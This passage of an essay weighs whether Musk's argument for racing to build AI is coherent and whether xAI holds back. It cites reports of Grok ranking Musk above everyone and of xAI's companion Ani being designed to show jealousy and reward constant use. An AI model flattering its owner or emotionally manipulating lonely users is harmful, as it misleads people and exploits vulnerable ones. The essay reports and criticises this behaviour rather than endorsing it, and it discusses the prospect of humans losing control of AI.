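Everything else depends on the third premise. Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff in August that humans will lose control of AI anyway, so SpaceX must build it first, which counts against that premise. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) objects that this argument makes no sense, because it shouldn't matter who builds a technology that nobody will be able to control. A country might build nuclear weapons to deter others from using theirs, but on Musk's account the disaster will happen regardless.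 Landymore adds that Musk didn't claim, as Anthropic does, that his company could be trusted to build AI more safely than the others.

I think Landymore gives up on the argument too early. Parents eventually lose control of their children too, but upbringing still matters. If humans are going to lose control of AI, then what the AI wants at that moment matters more than anything else, and the people who trained it will have been the last to influence that. This makes Musk's conclusion at least intelligible. The second-hand reports of the August meeting don't contain this reasoning, but he gave something like it when he presented xAI in 2023. He said then that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because a universe with humans in it is more interesting than one without.

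The strongest form of the defence is that dangerous AI is coming anyway, that the first laboratory to build it will shape its values, and that a laboratory devoted to truth would give it better values than its rivals would. A person who believed all this would have a duty to compete, because holding back would only let a worse laboratory build it first.

The step about values is the weakest, because an AI can be interested in people without caring about them. A commitment to truth would help more with persuasion, since an AI that never misled anyone would have to win people over honestly, although true statements can still be slanted. But xAI's record gives little reason to think that it knows how to produce such an AI. Grok's answers on climate change have been uneven, and for part of November 2025 it ranked Musk above everyone else. eWeek's *Elon Musk Tops Every Grok Matchup, No Matter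 the Prompt* adds that it preferred him to Tom Cruise as a film star because of his "unscripted chaos". The Decoder reported that Musk also admitted in court that xAI "partly" distils OpenAI's models, meaning that it trains its own models on their output. He called the practice standard, but it is a poor way to make sure that an AI has different values from OpenAI's.

Musk sometimes offers a more personal guarantee of safety. The Decoder, covering his lawsuit against OpenAI that spring, quotes him as saying, "If we build the robots, I can make sure that they're safe." That is hard to reconcile with what he reportedly told Cursor's staff a few months later. He might mean that he can make the early machines safe, or that robots are easier to control than the most advanced models. Otherwise, the two statements conflict more directly than his October post conflicts with Grok.

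Joining the AI race may also speed it up. Musk has now used the same reasoning to join it twice. He helped start OpenAI so that Google wouldn't be alone, and OpenAI became one of the companies he most wants to beat. He founded xAI after a dispute over who would control OpenAI. Founding xAI would be easier to defend if OpenAI had made the industry safer, but OpenAI added another competitor and eventually led to a lawsuit.

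### What he told the court

The trial in that lawsuit tested his reasons in public. It ended in the spring of 2026, five months before the October post, so nothing said there was a response to the warning. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He didn't have to explain this, because SpaceX was preparing to sell shares and securities rules limited what he could say.

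This is a better example of inconsistency than the October post, because here Musk was breaking a rule he had stated for everyone. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made a similar point. According to TechRadar, she found it "ironic" that, "despite these risks", he was creating a company "in the exact space". She later called the whole trial "a giant irony". The reporter for Local News Matters suggested some ironies she might have meant, including that the world's richest person was criticising OpenAI's leaders for getting rich from AI.

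The jury never had to decide whether Musk's concern for humanity was real, because it found unanimously that he had sued too late. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter that Musk signed. Asked what drives the AI industry, he told Axios "It's power" and dismissed the idea that anyone believed in the industry's love of humanity (*In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, 2026). Axios also reports that Musk left OpenAI after its other founders refused to give him more control.

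We would expect someone hungry for power to want control, but we would expect the same of someone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone and that he is the safest person to be in charge of it. One person can easily have both motives, which is one reason to judge Musk by what xAI does with the control he has.

### Other people who warn and build

If warning about AI while selling it is a contradiction, it is not unique to Musk. Altman, who runs OpenAI, predicted superhuman persuasion in 2023. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Anthropic called in 2026 for the world to have the option to "slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic went on building frontier AI. Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely, describes it as a "frustrating company" whose actions "often seem in tension with each other", and says its share-sale filing shows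 how its messages to investors differ from its other rhetoric.

All of these companies can argue that someone worse would otherwise get there first, but they can't all be right about who is worse. An outsider has no reason to accept the argument from one of them just because its chief executive finds it convincing, and each company should be a little less sure of it because so many rivals rely on it too.

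The comparison still helps because it shows that a company can exercise restraint without closing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay with a five-part plan for AI legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Critics may find the steps too small or the plan self-serving, since a company can lobby for rules that hurt its competitors more, but they have specific proposals and actions to check. Musk's October post proposed nothing, and xAI hasn't said what level of manipulation would stop it from releasing a model. Musk has been willing to do more in the past, when he supported SB 1047.

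So the third premise is false if "restrain" means "stop building", because a sincere person could believe Musk's prediction and still compete. It is much more plausible if "restrain" means taking inexpensive precautions that don't slow the company down. No version of the race argument requires Ani to be jealous, since designing her to say goodnight politely wouldn't delay SpaceX's progress toward superintelligence.

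The only reply I can see is that xAI needs the money its companions bring in, and that lonely customers are helping to fund a safer superintelligence. But no public revenue figure shows that the companions earn enough to matter. Even if they do, xAI would have to show that people pay specifically for the manipulative features, and explain why lonely people in particular should bear the burden.

### Has he held back?

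The fourth premise needs some qualification. xAI has corrected failures, added manipulation to its list of risks and trained its models to flatter people less. It may also have softened the companions' instructions since journalists published them. But there is no public record of xAI announcing that it removed the companions' jealousy or the rewards for constant use, and its published tests don't cover the companions.

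In June 2026 a former xAI engineer claimed in a California lawsuit that the company had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and discriminatory bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. This is one side of a dispute, and companies sometimes have unrelated reasons for firing people who complain. If a court finds that he is right, xAI will have done worse than fail to act, by firing someone who was pressing for the restraint that its owner's beliefs seem to call for.

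For the companions, present evidence supports the fourth premise and the modest version of the third. The critic therefore has a good case that Musk is irresponsible but a poor one that he is insincere. Musk could quite easily weaken the case for irresponsibility by telling xAI to have Ani let users leave without emotional protest and to publish the instructions it gives her.
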